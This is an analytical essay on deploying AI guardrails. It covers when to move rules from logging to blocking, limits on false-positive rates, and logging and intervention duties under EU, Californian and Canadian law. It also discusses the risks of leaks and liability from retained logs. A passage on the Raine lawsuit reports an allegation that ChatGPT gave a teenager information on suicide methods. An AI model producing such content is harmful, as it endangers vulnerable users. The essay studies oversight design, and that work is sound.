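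The deadline probably caused much, but not all, of the difference. Federal agencies were legally bound to comply, and DHS scanned their systems to check. A deadline that a company sets for itself and nobody checks would probably have less effect. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), from the US government's auditors, found that such directives often worked, but that DHS didn't consistently verify the progress agencies reported.

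### How far the older evidence applies to AI

The reasons for delay probably apply to AI too. Wrongful blocks produce complaints immediately, while missed violations often go unnoticed or harm someone outside the company. Whoever switches a rule to blocking will be blamed for the complaints but may get no credit for the violations the rule stops.

However, email rules are easier to get right than a classifier that reads ordinary language. A forged message fails a technical check of its origin, and once a company has listed all the services that send its mail, few legitimate messages should fail. A classifier will always flag some legitimate requests. In its firewall manual, VMware tells customers to keep correcting false positives until the firewall flags no legitimate traffic. A deployer who applied that standard to a classifier would probably never start blocking.

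AI rules may also need more upkeep. A new model or a new kind of agent can change the traffic enough to make an old trial useless. Content security policies similarly have to change whenever a website's scripts do. Airbnb changed its policy 222 times between May 2015 and December 2017.

### When to start blocking

Before the trial begins, each rule needs a named owner with the authority to switch it to blocking and back. The owner should receive both appeals and reports of missed violations, since someone who sees only one kind of error will tend to overcorrect for it. Report URI found that security settings improved steadily where a provider could turn them on by default, and listed others as having "stalled without active ownership".

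The owner also has to make sure the switch works. Before Wu's check went live, Wu found that the program never read the setting meant to activate the check. After Wu fixed that, the flags still had no effect on the quality scores for a day, even though the reports listed them as having one. A deployer can catch this kind of fault by sending a harmless test violation through the guardrail and confirming that it is blocked.

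The maximum false-positive rate can come from the cost rule. Blocking is worthwhile as long as the wrongful blocks cost less than the harm it prevents, so when violations are rare, the limit is approximately:

maximum false-positive rate = catch rate × base rate × (1 − r − d)H / C

With the figures from the worked example and no review of the log, the limit is 0.83 × 0.0001 × 200, or about 1.7 percent. If review averts 95 percent of the harm, the limit falls to 0.083 percent. The classifier's false positive rate of 0.4 percent is between these limits, so the choice between logging and blocking again depends on how much harm review averts. The lower limit also requires a larger trial, because showing a rate below 0.083 percent takes about 3,600 legitimate events without a false positive, compared with about 180 for the higher limit.

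The limit is only as accurate as the estimates of the catch rate and the base rate, which a trial measures badly. If the true base rate is a tenth of the deployer's estimate, the correct limit is also a tenth of the one the deployer calculated. A deployer who is unsure should use the lower estimate for minor harms and also set a minimum catch rate, so that nobody can meet the limit by weakening the rule.

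The deadline should depend on how quickly events arrive. If a rule checks 200 legitimate events a day, collecting 3,600 takes 18 days, so a month is reasonable. At the deadline, the owner has to start blocking, revise the rule and set a new deadline, assign someone to review the log permanently, or delete the rule. Leaving the rule in logging mode should require a written reason and the name of the person who will read the flags.

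Some violations do too much harm to allow during a trial. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which is a violation. If nobody reviews the log, a 30-day logging trial of the classifier in the worked example lets through about 25 violations that blocking would have stopped, at a cost of $25,000. Blocking from the start would cost about $6,000 in wrongful blocks, and would still be cheaper if the false-positive rate turned out to be four times as high.

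For leaked passwords, irreversible deletions and help with weapons, a deployer should therefore usually block from the first day and loosen the rule later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. Similarly, PayPal doesn't send a request if a required check for sensitive data can't finish. These rules need an owner and a deadline too. By that date, the owner should have read a sample of the blocked requests and either narrowed the rule or explained why the wrongful blocks are worth it.

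## Legal duties to log and the risks of keeping logs

The law sometimes limits a deployer's choice between logging and blocking. Some laws require companies to record what their AI systems do, and others require them to intervene when a user is in danger. A company can meet the recording requirements without blocking any violations. Keeping records also creates risks, because outsiders can steal them and courts can order companies to hand them over.

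### The EU's rules on records

The European Union's AI Act places its main logging duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. A chatbot or coding agent is usually not high-risk, but the same model can be when a company uses it to rank job applicants. The Act divides the logging duties between the deployer and the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name.

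| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend use if the system appears to endanger health, safety or basic rights |

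According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must capture events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must record when each use started and ended, which database was searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record.

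*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. A log might show that a recruiter approved a rejection at 2:02 p.m. but not whether the recruiter opened the application first, which may be the most important thing to know if approval fatigue is common.

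None of these duties applies yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of them were due to start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves their start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments left the wording of all four articles unchanged.

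Some systems may never have to comply. If a private company starts using a hiring system in November 2027, the rules will cover that system only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Even when the duties start, they won't require a guardrail to block anything automatically. Article 14 calls for a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt, but a person has to notice the problem and use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, to inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A deployer that stored its logs for six months without looking at them would meet the retention rule but probably break the monitoring rule.

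### Laws that require intervention

One new EU rule, in effect since December 2, 2026, does require prevention. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can easily and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. The regulation lists prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. A provider whose only safeguard was a filter in logging mode would struggle to argue that it prevented anything. Logs are still useful, because the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

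California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol to prevent it from producing suicide or self-harm content (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). The protocol must include referring users to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that it may cover some chatbots that weren't designed mainly for companionship. A similar New York law has required a protocol for identifying suicidal thoughts since November 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

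SB 243 doesn't require the company to end the conversation, have a person read it or contact anyone's family. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so a duty to refer users might have changed little in his case. The duty to prevent harmful content could have mattered more, because Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods.

From July 2027, companies must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report of their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the reports contain no personal information. That protects privacy but makes the count hard to interpret. A count of 10,000 could mean that 10,000 people each saw one referral, or that 100 people each saw 100 and kept talking. A company with a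 poor classifier will also report fewer referrals than one that detects most users at risk.

Canada's Bill C-34 would go further by requiring a regulated chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously harm anyone. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service that is available at that moment and lets the user interact with a person.

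The bill requires only "adequate" measures against harmful content in general, but its rule on interruptions has no such qualifier. Under a literal reading, a company breaks this rule whenever its classifier misses someone, so it has a strong reason to set a low threshold. Even at the 0.2 percent false-positive rate assumed earlier for OpenAI's software, the chatbot would needlessly interrupt after one harmless message in 500. If the user can return to the conversation, each interruption would do far less harm than losing it, but the rule doesn't specify when the chatbot may continue.

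### Reporting threats to the police

Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to file a safety plan with a new regulator. The plan would have to describe how often they notify the police and the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide when to do so. The bill wouldn't require them to report threats, and a company with no criteria could apparently comply by stating that it has none.

OpenAI had a threshold for contacting the police in June 2025, when it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. If the bill had been law, OpenAI would have had to disclose that threshold, and the regulator or the public might have objected to it earlier. But OpenAI could still have decided not to tell the police about the account.

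Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that companies shouldn't set their own thresholds for reporting users, since banks have to report suspicious transactions and health professionals have to report some dangerous patients. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a health professional has usually met the patient they report, while a chatbot company may have only a few ambiguous messages from one of its hundreds of millions of users.

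Others think the bill already goes too far. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that companies will treat the disclosure rule as encouragement to pass private chats to the police, who would otherwise need a judge's permission to get them. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

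As of December 5, 2026, the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide whether to add a duty to report.

### How a log can leak or end up in court

A guardrail's log can be unusually sensitive because it collects the messages that were flagged. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 password flags each week were real passwords. If the log keeps the full text for six months, it will contain about 1,560 real passwords, and a thief could take them all at once. The deployer can avoid this by masking each password before storing the entry and having the owner change the password.

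Masking works less well for flags that depend on context. A reviewer can't judge whether a message about a customer's finances broke a rule if masking has removed most of it. The deployer could keep the full text for two weeks, while reviewers need it, and then keep only the category, the time and the decision.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats.

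A court can also stop a company from deleting its logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but for several months it had to keep conversations that many users presumably thought were gone, even though those users were not involved in the lawsuit.

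OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025. The court then ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names reduces the harm to users but may not eliminate it, since someone who describes their job, town and illness can be recognised without a name.

The preservation order didn't cover business customers whose contracts stopped OpenAI from storing their data. A deletion schedule gives weaker protection, because a court can suspend it. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can also order the companies it supervises to retain any data it considers necessary to check their compliance. But customers who choose to have nothing stored lose some monitoring, such as the full details of OpenAI's alerts about agents.

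### When retention itself causes friction

Keeping a log can deter users even if nothing leaks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule led some evaluators to withhold proprietary prompts from Claude Fable 5 and kept the ARC Prize Foundation from running its verified evaluation. A private test question loses much of its value once outsiders have a copy, so these evaluators had good reason to refuse even if they trusted Anthropic.

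A retention rule affects every request, not only those a guardrail flags and might wrongly block. In the earlier worked example, wrongful blocks cost $20,000 per million actions. Retention would cost as much if users withheld one request in 50,000 to keep it confidential and lost $1,000 each time. Switching to blocking mode doesn't avoid this cost if the deployer keeps the same log.

How long a log should be kept depends on its purpose. Thirty days may be enough to trace an attack spread over many requests, since Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign. But about eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so a company that kept records for only six months would have deleted the flagged conversations before the attack. Bill C-34 would make social media companies that remove content inciting violence preserve it for a year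 and then generally destroy it, but the bill's rules for chatbots contain no equivalent.

### Logs as workplace surveillance

An employee might ask the company's assistant how to request leave for depression. If a self-harm filter flags the message, even wrongly, the security team reading the log can see medical information that the employee never meant to share with the employer.

European law allows employers to monitor staff within limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's personal messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to privacy, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the employer had told him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring. They also hadn't properly considered whether a less intrusive method would have worked. For an AI deployer, this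 suggests telling staff what the guardrail records and storing only flagged messages if that is enough.

The AI Act will add to these limits by requiring employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour count as high-risk. A guardrail that only looks for leaked passwords probably isn't high-risk, but it might become so if managers began to use its scores in performance reviews. A deployer should therefore decide at the start who may read the log and for what purpose.

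Surveillance can also push staff to personal accounts, as bans sometimes do, and the log then misses what they do there. The cost rule counts harm that moves elsewhere because of blocking but not harm that moves because of logging, so it makes logging look better than it is in workplaces where people distrust logging.

### Whether a recorded flag creates liability

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff generally has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. A dated flag with a high score is good evidence of foreseeability. Raine's parents rely heavily on the 377 flags that they say OpenAI's software raised. If OpenAI had never run the software, the parents would have had a harder time showing what the company knew. A cautious company might therefore decide not to run such software.

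In 1991, a federal court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it had not reviewed the text. In 1995, a New York court treated Prodigy, another online service, as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened them with software. The service that tried to remove harmful posts therefore faced more liability. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, partly to undo this result. However, that law protects companies from liability for content someone else provides, and a chatbot's answers are arguably the company's own.

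Other cases support the reply that failing to look is no defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather reports that would have kept them in port. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable anyway. A plaintiff could argue that an AI company without a self-harm classifier is in the same position, especially now that such classifiers are cheap and common.

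California's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to threats of violence in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient is dangerous, so a therapist can't escape the duty by paying no attention. But the duty arises from the relationship between therapist and patient, and a court could decide that a chatbot company has no comparable relationship with its users.

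Deliberate ignorance can also count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact was very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that switched off its classifier after seeing alarming results might meet this test, though one that never thought of installing a classifier probably would not.

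An invented example shows why it matters which view the courts adopt. Suppose 100 of a company's users would come to serious harm in a year, review of the log would prevent half of the cases, and each successful claim costs $1 million:

| Company's policy | Users harmed | Share of claims that succeed | Cost of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 100 | 10% | $10 million |
| A log that nobody reads | 100 | 50% | $50 million |
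| A log with review | 50 | 20% | $10 million |

Once the company adds the reviewers' wages, keeping no log is its cheapest option, although review would spare 50 people. If courts treated a company that chose not to keep a log as harshly as one that ignored its log, keeping no log would also cost $50 million, and review would be cheapest as long as it cost less than $40 million. Collecting flags and leaving them unread is the company's worst choice under either approach.

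No court seems to have decided whether a flag from an AI guardrail creates a duty to act. A mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including negligence, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The Raine case and British Columbia's lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge may produce clearer answers.

SB 243 lets people sue if a violation of the law injures them. A company that runs a companion chatbot without a protocol violates the law even if it never recorded a flag, so some plaintiffs can sue without relying on the company's logs.
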